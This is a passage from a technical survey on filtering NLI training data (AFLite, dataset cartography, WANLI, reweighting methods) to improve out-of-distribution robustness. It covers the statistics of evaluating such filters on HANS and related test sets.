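With equal epochs, the model trained on F gets a third as many updates, and training may stop before it has learned the task. With equal steps, it sees every example nine times and has more chances to memorise them, including the wrong labels that a filter for hard examples tends to keep. Neither choice affects the comparison between F and R, which are the same size. It is safest to compare F with D under both budgets, because if F wins under both, the budget is probably not the reason.

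A short training budget can also make a model look robust. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) cites work in which pretrained models gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness. A model that takes a third as many steps may therefore keep more of the robustness it got from pretraining, whichever examples it trains on. If so, the model trained on R should show the same benefit.

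People usually choose the learning rate and similar settings on the full dataset, and those settings may work less well on a smaller one. In a fair comparison, every arm gets the same search over these settings. Zhou and colleagues found in preliminary tests that tuning made little difference to their NLI results. But when Miller and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise animals in camera-trap photographs, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed how OOD accuracy related to ID accuracy.

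### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and researchers usually test the one with the best score on ID validation data. This keeps the OOD sets unseen, but scores on some of those sets barely correlate with the ID score, so for them the choice of checkpoint is close to arbitrary.

Zhou and colleagues compared choosing a checkpoint on MultiNLI with choosing it on 80% of each OOD set, using the other 20% for testing. Choosing on OOD data raised BERT-base's mean score from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS, from 59.9% to 66.0% on the word overlap stress test and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical stress test. So if a researcher chose the filtered model's checkpoint on OOD data and the full-data model's on ID data, filtering could appear to add about seven points even if it had no effect.

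Using OOD data for model selection is legitimate if every arm does it, but the experiment then measures how well the model does when labelled examples from the new source are already available. With HANS, a split that ignores templates also puts near-copies of the test pairs in the data used for selection.

### Variation between training runs

Even with all these decisions fixed, the same data can produce very different models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training pairs. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On the simplest of these pairs, where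 the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

A researcher who trained one model per arm could therefore find a difference of tens of points between two arms with identical training data.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that dividing the same 100 models by lexical overlap score gives essentially the same groups as dividing them by the basin they ended up in. A basin is a region of low training loss separated from other such regions by higher loss. A filter might work by changing how often runs end in the better basin. The mean score would not reveal this, so it is worth publishing the score of every run.

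Zhou and colleagues trained other models ten times each on SNLI and MultiNLI combined and found similar instability. RoBERTa-large had a standard deviation of 0.17 points on the matched half of MultiNLI, 0.30 on SNLI-hard, 0.99 on HANS and 5.25 on the numerical stress test. HANS as a whole looks steadier than its lexical overlap pairs partly because the non-entailed pairs of that type make up only a sixth of it, so a standard deviation of 12 points on them contributes only two points to the total.

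HANS has 30,000 pairs, so it may seem odd that its scores vary at all. The explanation is that the pairs are not independent. Let C_i be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it does not. Across runs, the variance of the accuracy on N examples is

Var(acc) = (1/N²) Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(C_i, C_j),

where the second sum covers every pair of examples with i < j. The first term shrinks as the test set grows. The second need not, and it is large when many examples are right or wrong together, as pairs from one template tend to be. For BERT-base on HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, but the first term alone would give only 0.10. By that measure, 30,000 HANS pairs are worth about 130 independent ones. A confidence interval computed from the size of the test set would be far too narrow.

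Larger models can vary more between training runs than smaller ones. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a paraphrase task gave a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The paper estimates that these would be 0.21 and 2.08 on an unlimited test set. Most of BERT-base's variation came from chance in which examples were in the test set, while BERT-large's runs differed in quality.

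### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that each arm has n runs, that scores within an arm have standard deviation σ, and that the true means of the two arms differ by δ. The difference between the observed means then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, δ has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, so

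δ = 2.80 σ√(2/n), which gives n ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)².

This is slightly optimistic when n is small, because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs. Adding one run per arm roughly corrects for it. The table includes that extra run. Its standard deviations come from Zhou and colleagues, except in the last row, where they come from McCoy and colleagues.

| Test set and model | Standard deviation | Runs per arm to detect 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
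|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, BERT-base | 0.24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| HANS, all pairs, BERT-base | 1.5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Numerical stress test, RoBERTa-large | 5.25 | 110 | 19 | 6 |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap, BERT-base | 12 | 567 | 92 | 24 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many runs. Few people will fine-tune a model 92 times per arm, so in practice only large effects can be detected on the least stable tests.

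If the variance also differs between arms, (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 replaces σ² in the formula. Le Bras and colleagues used five runs per arm, and two of their HANS results show how much the spread matters. Compared with training on all of SNLI, AFLite's subset raised RoBERTa's mean score on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 28.2% to 46.3%, and on non-entailed constituent pairs from 21.7% to 38.5%. The gains are similar, but the standard deviations were 3.4 and 6.0 points for subsequences, and 7.1 and 15.2 for constituents. Allowing for unequal variances, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 26 points for the subsequence gain, and from about −2 to 35 for the constituent gain.

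Reporting the best run instead of the mean makes the comparison less fair, because it favours whichever arm is less stable. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With the spreads just given for constituent pairs, reporting the best run would widen the gap by about seven points.

Testing on many sets also raises the risk of a false positive. If a filter does nothing and a researcher checks ten independent scores at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. Choosing the main score beforehand helps.

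### Reporting only half of a balanced test

If a paper reports only the non-entailment half of HANS, a model that merely predicts entailment less often can appear to have improved. This table uses invented figures for a model tested on HANS before and after a change to its training data.

| | Entailment pairs correct | Non-entailment pairs correct | Overall accuracy | Pairs labelled entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
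| Before | 98% | 30% | 64% | 84% |
| After | 80% | 48% | 64% | 66% |

Reporting only the non-entailment pairs would show a gain of 18 points, but accuracy on the entailment pairs, which make up the other half, fell by 18 points, so overall accuracy is unchanged. The model now answers "entailment" less often, perhaps because the new training set has fewer entailments, and it is no better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

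Reporting scores on both halves exposes this. A stricter check is to raise the full-data model's probability threshold for "entailment" until it gives that answer as often as the filtered model does. If the two models then score about the same on both halves, filtering has changed only how readily the model answers "entailment".

The problem still matters because people use HANS to evaluate methods for removing artifacts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible shortcuts, then debiases classifiers trained on MultiNLI, and reports gains of up to 12.58 points in HANS accuracy. Readers need the scores on both halves of HANS to interpret such a gain.

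### Effective robustness

Filtering usually changes ID accuracy as well as OOD accuracy, and more accurate models tend to do better on both. Effective robustness separates the two. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, defines it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the OOD set, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. To find β, Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. They converted both accuracies to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and fitted a straight line.

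One model they tested, an EfficientNet-L2 also trained on 300 million images outside ImageNet, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. An ordinary model with that accuracy would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, so β is 79.7%. This one lost only 7.5 points and scored 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points.

A model can have a positive ρ even when its OOD accuracy has fallen, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the OOD accuracy of the changed model minus that of the original. For a filter, this is A(F) − A(D). On a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, models trained on adversarial perturbations scored an average of 6.7 points above what their ordinary accuracy predicted (effective robustness), but the ResNet-50s among them scored an average of 8.5 points below the models they were meant to improve on (relative robustness). A filter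 can produce the same pattern if it lowers ID accuracy more than OOD accuracy.

When Taori and colleagues trained on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half to a thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also describes this as an important property of the measure. A researcher can therefore train on random subsets of several sizes to draw the line for the architecture in use. The filtered model's height above the line then compares it with a randomly filtered model that has the same ID accuracy, rather than one trained on the same number of examples.

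### When the trend holds

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary models follow a line. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, using the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale, ID accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNetV2, and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set for CIFAR-10. Older methods such as nearest neighbours also followed the CIFAR-10 line. Changing the settings, the length of training or the size of a random training subset moved models along the line but not off it.

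ID accuracy does not predict accuracy well under every shift. On Camelyon17, which tests models on detecting tumours in tissue samples from a hospital outside the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital. Averaging over ten runs did not remove the spread. On CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, ID accuracy explained only 44% of the variance in accuracy on the noisy images. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves.

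A simple mathematical model by Miller and colleagues suggests when to expect a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. In the model, each class is a normally distributed cloud of points, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres partly in a random direction. If linear classifiers are chosen independently of that direction, their ID and OOD accuracies lie close to a single line on the probit scale, and closer still when the data have many dimensions. The line can disappear if someone who knows the classifiers picks the direction.

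HANS and ImageNet-A were built with knowledge of how models fail, and accuracy on neither set follows a simple line against ID accuracy. In 100 runs of BERT on MultiNLI, ID accuracy was almost the same but HANS scores varied widely, so no β could have predicted those scores. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found that the trend bends at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to select the images. Weaker models score close to chance. Among the strongest models, each extra point on the matching ImageNet classes comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A filter that lowers a strong model's ordinary accuracy by one point could therefore lower its ImageNet-A accuracy by many points without changing the cues it uses.

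*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with nuisance features (features irrelevant to the task) can reverse the trend, so that higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. A filter that keeps hard examples also raises the share of wrong labels, so a line fitted to models trained on D or R may not apply to models trained on F.

### Choosing the ID reference

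The formula also needs a standard test set that is ID for every model in the comparison. Filtering complicates this. If a filter removes most of the typical images from ImageNet, the ordinary validation set still contains them, so it is no longer quite ID for the filtered model. The model may score lower on it because it has seen few typical images. The lower score reduces the model's expected OOD accuracy and so raises its effective robustness, even though it recognises nothing new.

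Pretraining on other data raises the same difficulty. Miller and colleagues call the fine-tuning dataset ID, whatever data the model was pretrained on. They also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10. These models followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets, presumably because neither set was ID for them. Two CLIP models fell between this line and the ordinary one. So for models trained on web images, ρ depends partly on which dataset the researcher chooses as the reference. Researchers can check whether their conclusion depends on that choice by using one reference for all arms, repeating the calculation with a second, and always reporting the raw accuracies.

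### Whether the fault lies in the data or the model

A low OOD score may mean that the training data never taught the model what the test requires, or that the model cannot learn it. Fine-tuning on a few of the test's own items, the method from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* already described for the stress tests, helps to tell these apart. Training stops once accuracy on the original development data has not improved for five epochs. The researcher then tests the model on both the original test set and the rest of the OOD set. There are three outcomes:

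- The model now does about as well on the OOD set as on the original one. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
- The OOD score stays low. The model has trouble with the task itself, even after some exposure to it.
- Accuracy on the original test set falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because their label proportions or artifacts differ.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the conflict between datasets in a related task, deciding whether a table of facts supports a sentence. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples raised its score on the altered test sets and lowered it on the original ones. A recovered score can also be misleading if the model has learned only the quirks of the test set. This happened in Naik and colleagues' retraining experiment, and *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*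 (2024) raises the same possibility. Holding back whole templates or phrases from the fine-tuning examples guards against this.

In a filtering study, inoculation is most useful on the full-data model, before anyone builds a filter. If the OOD score stays low after fine-tuning on OOD examples, changing the training subset is unlikely to help. If a few hundred examples are enough for the score to recover, the training data are at fault. Because a filter can only remove examples, it has a chance of working when the useful ones are already in the dataset but heavily outnumbered, like the 261 MultiNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut.

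## Results for natural language inference

Filtering SNLI has raised scores on several OOD test sets, most of all on HANS, but the gains are uneven and both main experiments have limitations. Le Bras and colleagues repeated most of their AFLite runs five times but reported results for only half of HANS. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested dataset cartography on both SNLI and MultiNLI, but they used one OOD test set and reported only the best of three runs.

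### AFLite on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, on the 182,000 pairs that AFLite kept, and on 182,000 pairs chosen at random. They tested the models on HANS, NLI Diagnostics and the stress tests without further training. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The HANS rows cover only pairs whose correct answer is non-entailment.

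| Test | Full SNLI | Random third | AFLite's third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 (2.2) | 56.6 (14.7) | 94.1 (3.5) |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 (3.4) | 19.6 (5.6) | 46.3 (6.0) |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 (7.1) | 13.8 (2.9) | 38.5 (15.2) |
| Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8 (1.6) | 56.4 (0.8) | 53.9 (1.6) |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9 (2.5) | 68.4 (3.0) | 79.1 (1.0) |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8 (0.8) | 78.6 (0.4) | 79.5 (0.4) |

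On HANS, training on AFLite's subset of SNLI gave higher scores than training on the full dataset, and its lead over a random subset was much larger. For lexical overlap, training on a random third of SNLI lowered the score by 31.8 points. Using the third selected by AFLite instead raised it by 37.5 points, to 5.7 points above the full dataset. For subsequences, the drop was 8.6 points and the gain 26.7. For constituents, they were 7.9 and 24.7.

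AFLite's lead over the random subset is also better established than its lead over the full dataset. Allowing for the spread between runs, the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the random subset is roughly 19 to 56 points for lexical overlap, 18 to 35 for subsequences and 6 to 43 for constituents. For its lead over the full dataset, the interval is about 1 to 10 points for lexical overlap and includes zero for constituents.

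Part of the random subset's low score may come from short training. Every model trained for three epochs with 92 pairs per step, so the full-data model took about 17,900 steps and the other two about 5,900. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a new NLI dataset, cites a finding by Tu and colleagues that models learn the counterexamples to an artifact better when they train for longer. The full-data model had that advantage over both subset models, but AFLite's model still beat it on HANS, so a shortage of steps can't explain AFLite's gain.

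Filtering changed results little outside HANS. On the diagnostics, training on AFLite's subset instead of all of SNLI raised scores for logic from 57.8% to 58.7% and for lexical semantics from 65.7% to 66.5%, but lowered them for predicate-argument structure from 72.6% to 69.9%. On the distraction stress tests, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.0%. In the table, the random subset did best only on the knowledge items.

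Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the filtered models match or exceed the full-data model on all these tests, to within the standard deviation. The loss on predicate-argument structure doesn't fit that conclusion. Its standard deviations are only 1.3 and 0.9 points, and the 95% interval for the change runs from about −4.4 to −1.0. It is the only one of the seven changes outside HANS whose interval excludes zero. With seven comparisons, there is about a 30% chance of at least one such result by luck, so the loss may not be real. Still, it is some evidence against the view that the model has learned to read sentence structure more carefully, because predicate-argument items test who did what to whom, which a model also has to work out for the lexical overlap pairs in HANS.

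### Possible causes of the HANS gain

AFLite may have weakened the link between word overlap and entailment in the training data, as filtering was intended to do. Le Bras and colleagues note that the removed pairs have more word overlap than the remaining pairs. For example, one removed entailment has a premise about a little girl with a hat who sits in the sand, and the hypothesis "The girl is wearing a hat."

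Another possible cause is the surplus of neutral pairs in filtered SNLI, though Le Bras and colleagues don't give counts. If the share of entailment pairs also fell, the model may simply have learned to predict entailment less often.

A small change in the share of entailments in the training data would probably not be enough to explain the gain. If the share fell from a third to a quarter, the odds of entailment would fall from 1:2 to 1:3, and a well-calibrated model would multiply its odds of entailment for any pair by two thirds. A pair with a 60% probability of entailment would drop to 50%, so only pairs between 50% and 60% would change label. To produce AFLite's gain on subsequences this way, about 18% of the pairs would have to be in that range. That seems unlikely, because fine-tuned models often give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

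The surplus of neutral pairs could matter even if the share of entailments stayed the same. A model that gives entailment a probability of 40% and the other two labels 30% each predicts entailment. If half of the contradiction probability shifts to neutral, neutral has 45% and the prediction changes to non-entailment, even though entailment still has 40%. McCoy and colleagues found that adding the neutral and contradiction scores together made little difference for their models, but their training data had balanced labels.

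Accuracy on the entailment half of HANS would help to distinguish between these explanations. Averaged over the three heuristics, AFLite raised accuracy on the non-entailment pairs from 46.1% to 59.6%. If accuracy on the entailment pairs fell by more than this 13.5-point gain, the filtered model would be worse on HANS as a whole. A fall that large is possible because models trained on full NLI datasets usually get nearly all HANS entailments right.

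The noise test gives some indirect evidence that the AFLite model did not simply start predicting "entailment" less often. The test uses ordinary MultiNLI pairs with one typing error each, and the three labels are about equally common. A model that had become less likely to predict entailment in general would lose accuracy on these pairs, and the AFLite model lost only 0.3 points. It may still have become less likely to predict entailment for pairs with high word overlap, which are the only kind in HANS.

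Even so, the filtered models labelled more of these pairs correctly over five runs, and the difference on lexical overlap and subsequences is hard to explain by chance. It is unclear whether the models became better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones. A 2022 comparison by Gokhale and colleagues also reports NLI figures for AFLite, but it is not an independent replication.

### AFLite on Adversarial NLI

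Le Bras and colleagues trained models on either all of SNLI or the subset selected by AFLite, then fine-tuned them on the training data for each round of Adversarial NLI before testing them on that round. Using AFLite's subset instead of all of SNLI raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third.

These gains are weaker evidence than the HANS scores. Le Bras and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different seeds, because each repeat needed further fine-tuning, and each round has only about a thousand test pairs. With that many pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to get the same pairs right. The first-round gain of 6.6 points is about three times that standard error,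 but the third-round gain of 2.7 is only slightly larger than it, and the second-round gain of 0.8 is well below it. These standard errors do not include the variation between training runs.

This experiment also had no random subset. A model trained on less SNLI takes fewer steps away from its pretrained weights, and it might adapt better to long Wikipedia premises for that reason alone. Such an effect is possible, since the random subset did raise the score on knowledge items.

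Le Bras and colleagues also ran AFLite on MultiNLI, but only to make a harder benchmark, so their OOD results for NLI come from one training set and one model. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.3% with the original data to 66.2% when they trained and tested it on the filtered data. The paper's table lists these figures under another dataset, QNLI, but the text assigns the 66.2% to MultiNLI, which fits RoBERTa's usual scores better.

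### Dataset cartography on SNLI and MultiNLI

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a third of SNLI or MultiNLI, choosing either the most ambiguous examples or the hardest to learn. They tested these models on only one independently built test set, NLI Diagnostics. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best of three runs.

| Training data | SNLI: own test set | SNLI: Diagnostics | MultiNLI: matched | MultiNLI: mismatched | MultiNLI: Diagnostics |
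|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 65.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 89.2 | 64.6 |
| Hardest third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 65.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 66.9 |

Models trained on the most ambiguous third of the data scored higher on the diagnostics than models trained on the full dataset, by 1.7 points for SNLI and 1.9 for MultiNLI. Their in-distribution accuracy hardly changed, and the largest loss was 0.8 points, on the mismatched half of MultiNLI. Models trained on the hardest third did about as well on the diagnostics as those trained on the full dataset, even though that third contains most of the wrong labels.

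Comparing each filtered model with the full-data model from the same study shows where the gains arose. In the table, "logic" refers to the column that Swayamdipta and colleagues label "Lex.", since they list lexical semantics separately.

| Diagnostics category | AFLite, SNLI | Ambiguous third, SNLI | Ambiguous third, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.1 | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| Logic | +0.9 | +3.9 | +3.6 |
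| Lexical semantics | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Predicate-argument structure | −2.7 | 0.0 | +2.6 |

Cartography's largest gains are in logic for both datasets, so they are less likely to be due to chance alone. But both columns come from the same 1,105 test pairs, so a few pairs that happen to suit models trained on the ambiguous subsets could raise both scores.

The overall gains amount to about 19 test pairs for SNLI and 21 for MultiNLI. Whether a lead of 19 pairs could be due to chance depends on D, the number of pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, the lead has a standard error of about √D. A lead of 19 is then significant at the 5% level only if 19 > 1.96√D, so D must be below about 94, or 8.5% of the test set. Two models that are each wrong on nearly 40% of the pairs could easily differ on more than that. Taking the best of three runs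 adds further uncertainty.

Ordinary differences in training also change these scores by more than filtering does. Liu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on all of MultiNLI, and their model scored 68.5% on the diagnostics, 3.5 points above the full-data model of Swayamdipta and colleagues and 1.6 above their best filtered one. On SNLI, the full-data models in the AFLite and cartography papers differ by 4.7 points on predicate-argument structure. The papers used different numbers of epochs and reported their runs differently, so these differences don't invalidate a gain measured within one study. But better settings for the full dataset might improve scores as much as filtering does.

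The strongest evidence for cartography comes from QNLI, a related two-label task in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Swayamdipta and colleagues reported the mean of three runs for this task and tested the models on Adversarial SQuAD, where each passage has an added distractor sentence. Accuracy there was 81.7% with the full dataset, 78.3% with a random third and 83.9% with the most ambiguous third. The gain of 2.2 points over the full dataset has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 3.5 points, and in-distribution accuracy was almost the same (93.7% and 93.8%).

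Swayamdipta and colleagues compared AFLite and cartography directly on WinoGrande, the fill-in-the-blank task, and also tested the models on an older collection of similar problems. On that collection, training on the full dataset gave 86.0% accuracy, the most ambiguous third 87.6%, AFLite's third 86.6%, a random third 85.6% and the most-forgotten third 84.8%. The collection has only 424 problems, so the ambiguous third's lead over AFLite's is about four problems. The diagnostics were the only OOD test of their SNLI and MultiNLI models, so their work doesn't show whether training on the ambiguous examples would improve results on HANS, as AFLite did.

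### A smaller model

The same selection rule can be much less effective with another model. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) repeated the cartography experiment on SNLI with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, and trained one model on each subset. The paper calls SNLI's own development and test sets out-of-distribution, but they come from the same source as the training data, so the scores measure in-distribution accuracy.

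| Training data | SNLI test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full dataset | 89.8 |
| Random third | 87.9 |
| Easiest third | 82.9 |
| Most ambiguous third | 88.9 |
| Hardest third | 58.6 |
| Easiest sixth and most ambiguous sixth | 88.1 |
| Hardest sixth and most ambiguous sixth | 40.2 |

Training on the ambiguous third again gave results close to those from the full dataset. The hardest third gave only 58.6%, whereas RoBERTa-large reached 91.8% with its own hardest third. Bishnu and Gondoputro blame mislabelled pairs, several of which they found among the hard examples. Wrong labels probably contribute, but RoBERTa-large's hardest third contained them too. Another possible reason is that a weaker model depends more on artifacts. Its hardest examples would then include many in which the usual cue points to the wrong label, and a model trained mostly on such examples could learn the cue in reverse.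 Some of the low scores may also come from failed training runs, since each subset was run only once.

### Writing new pairs instead of only removing old ones

Liu and colleagues compared training sets for RoBERTa-large, including MultiNLI combined with the machine-written pairs that Wu and colleagues had selected using their z-statistic filter. These pairs nearly doubled the size of MultiNLI.

Liu and colleagues also built a dataset of their own, WANLI, which uses cartography to decide what kind of pair to write:

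1. They trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and took the most ambiguous quarter of the examples as seeds.
2. For each seed, they found the four examples with the same label that the model represented most similarly. These tended to require similar reasoning.
3. They showed all five examples to the language model GPT-3, which wrote up to five new pairs on the same pattern.
4. They discarded malformed pairs and kept the half that the RoBERTa model was least settled about.
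5. Two crowd workers labelled each pair, and could revise or discard it.

The fourth step needs a modified measure, because a new pair has no label yet and the model has never trained on it. Liu and colleagues ran the pair through the checkpoint from each epoch, calculated how much the probability of each label varied, and took the largest value:

σ_max(x) = max over labels y of the standard deviation of p_e(y | x) across epochs e.

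On MultiNLI pairs held out from training, this estimate had a correlation of 0.53 with ordinary variability, so it is a fairly rough substitute.

The table compares accuracy (%) after training on MultiNLI, the two combinations, and WANLI alone. HANS scores cover both entailment and non-entailment pairs. None of these training sets includes Adversarial NLI data.

| Training data | Pairs | Diagnostics | HANS | Adversarial NLI |
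|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 68.5 | 78.1 | 32.4 |
| MultiNLI and Wu and colleagues' pairs | 754,000 | 66.4 | 80.5 | 33.4 |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 71.6 | 82.0 | 36.8 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 72.7 | 89.3 | 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues' pairs raised the HANS score by 2.4 points but lowered the diagnostics score by 2.1, so in this experiment they helped the model avoid relying on word overlap but did not help in general. Wu and colleagues designed the filter for specific features, including word overlap, so a gain limited to those features would not be surprising.

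WANLI did much better, but filtering is only one possible reason. Its pairs are newly written, modelled on ambiguous examples from MultiNLI, and people who had passed a qualification test labelled them. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much each step contributed, because each variant would have required collecting another large dataset. They did compare WANLI with MultiNLI subsets of the same size, chosen by AFLite, by ambiguity or at random, and training on WANLI gave better results on every test set.

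The last two rows are closer to a test of filtering. The combined set contains all of WANLI, so training on WANLI alone is equivalent to removing the MultiNLI pairs, about four fifths of the data. Removing them raised accuracy by 7.3 points on HANS, 4.3 on Adversarial NLI and 1.1 on the diagnostics, but lowered it from 89.9% to 80.2% on the matched half of MultiNLI. The comparison lacks a random subset of the combined data, but smaller training sets usually lower HANS scores, so the smaller size is unlikely to have caused the gain on HANS.

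The gain on HANS also can't come from a shortage of entailments in WANLI. Only 15% of WANLI's training pairs are contradictions, because GPT-3 was poor at imitating them, but 37% are entailments, slightly more than the third in MultiNLI. A model that learned these proportions would predict entailment more often and do worse on the HANS pairs that models usually get wrong.

WANLI has fewer of the old artifacts but some new ones. With balanced labels and equal amounts of data, fastText predicted the label from the hypothesis alone with 41.6% accuracy on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. Its accuracy from the premise alone was 42.9% on WANLI. In MultiNLI, the premise alone doesn't help predict the label, because each premise appears with all three labels.

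### Reweighting, and training again on hard examples

Training can also reduce the influence of easy examples without deleting them. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues (2021) train a model on all the data, then continue training it on the examples it forgot. Because the model trains on every easy example at least once, this should avoid the training collapse that small, difficult subsets can cause. If the method succeeds, that would show that hard examples deserve more emphasis, but not that easy ones should be removed.

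Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods of this general kind on HANS in 2026. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI, with three runs per method. Most of the methods use the proposed shortcuts that the classifier had turned out to rely on, such as high word overlap or a negation in the hypothesis:

- Balanced fine-tuning continues training on a subset in which each shortcut is equally common with every label.
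- Product of experts trains a small model on the shortcuts alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model learns less from pairs that the shortcuts already explain. A weighted version also gives more weight to rare combinations of shortcut and label.
- Just Train Twice needs no list of shortcuts. It trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong.
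- LEACE changes no training data. It removes the directions associated with the shortcuts from the model's internal representation.

Ravuru and Srivastava give overall HANS accuracy and a score for each of the three types of non-entailment pair. Because HANS is balanced, the entailment accuracy is 2A − N, where A is the overall accuracy and N is the average of the three non-entailment scores. The entailment accuracies in the table come from this formula.

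| Method | BERT: non-entailment | BERT: entailment | BERT: all | RoBERTa: non-entailment | RoBERTa: entailment | RoBERTa: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.4 | 99.4 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 98.5 | 74.5 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 16.3 | 97.3 | 56.8 | 55.9 | 97.6 | 76.7 |
| Product of experts | 32.9 | 94.8 | 63.8 | 58.9 | 97.1 | 78.0 |
| Product of experts, weighted | 36.5 | 93.5 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 95.4 | 78.6 |
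| Just Train Twice | 31.2 | 85.2 | 58.2 | 50.6 | 94.3 | 72.5 |
| LEACE | 40.1 | 74.6 | 57.3 | 72.4 | 70.7 | 71.6 |

The best method, weighted product of experts, raised BERT's overall accuracy by 12.6 points. Accuracy rose by 31 points on non-entailment pairs and fell by about six on entailment pairs, so most of the gain is a real improvement in telling the two apart. Ravuru and Srivastava state that entailment accuracy stays above 97% for every method except LEACE, but their scores imply lower figures for several others, including 85% for Just Train Twice on BERT.

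Reporting only non-entailment accuracy can hide losses on the entailment pairs, as LEACE shows. On RoBERTa it has the highest non-entailment score in the table, 22 points above ordinary training, but its overall accuracy is three points lower. Ravuru and Srivastava report its entailment accuracy as 59%, even lower than the 71% implied by the other scores. AFLite gained 13.5 points on the non-entailment pairs. It may have lost little elsewhere, like weighted product of experts, which gained 11.2 points on RoBERTa, or it may have lost more, like LEACE. The published scores are not enough to tell which.

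If AFLite's entailment accuracy did stay high, its gain on HANS would be about as large as the best reweighting method's gain on RoBERTa. The comparison is rough, because AFLite's models were larger and trained on SNLI instead of MultiNLI. Reweighting has the practical advantage of keeping all the data. Product of experts, for instance, lowered BERT's accuracy by at most 1.2 points on the matched half of MultiNLI. AFLite's advantage is that it doesn't need a list of shortcuts.

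Just Train Twice is the closest of these methods to training again on forgotten examples, since both emphasise examples the first model got wrong. It raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. It also lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI, which none of these models had trained on, from 80.1% to 75.4%. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes from shortcuts, so a larger share of its remaining errors may come from wrong or disputed labels, and giving those examples extra weight would do harm.

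Ravuru and Srivastava also checked for reliance on negation by measuring accuracy on neutral MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation. Weighted product of experts raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for BERT and from 71% to 77% for RoBERTa. There are only 87 such pairs, so each one changes accuracy by more than a percentage point, but the results point in the same direction as those on HANS.

### Stronger models

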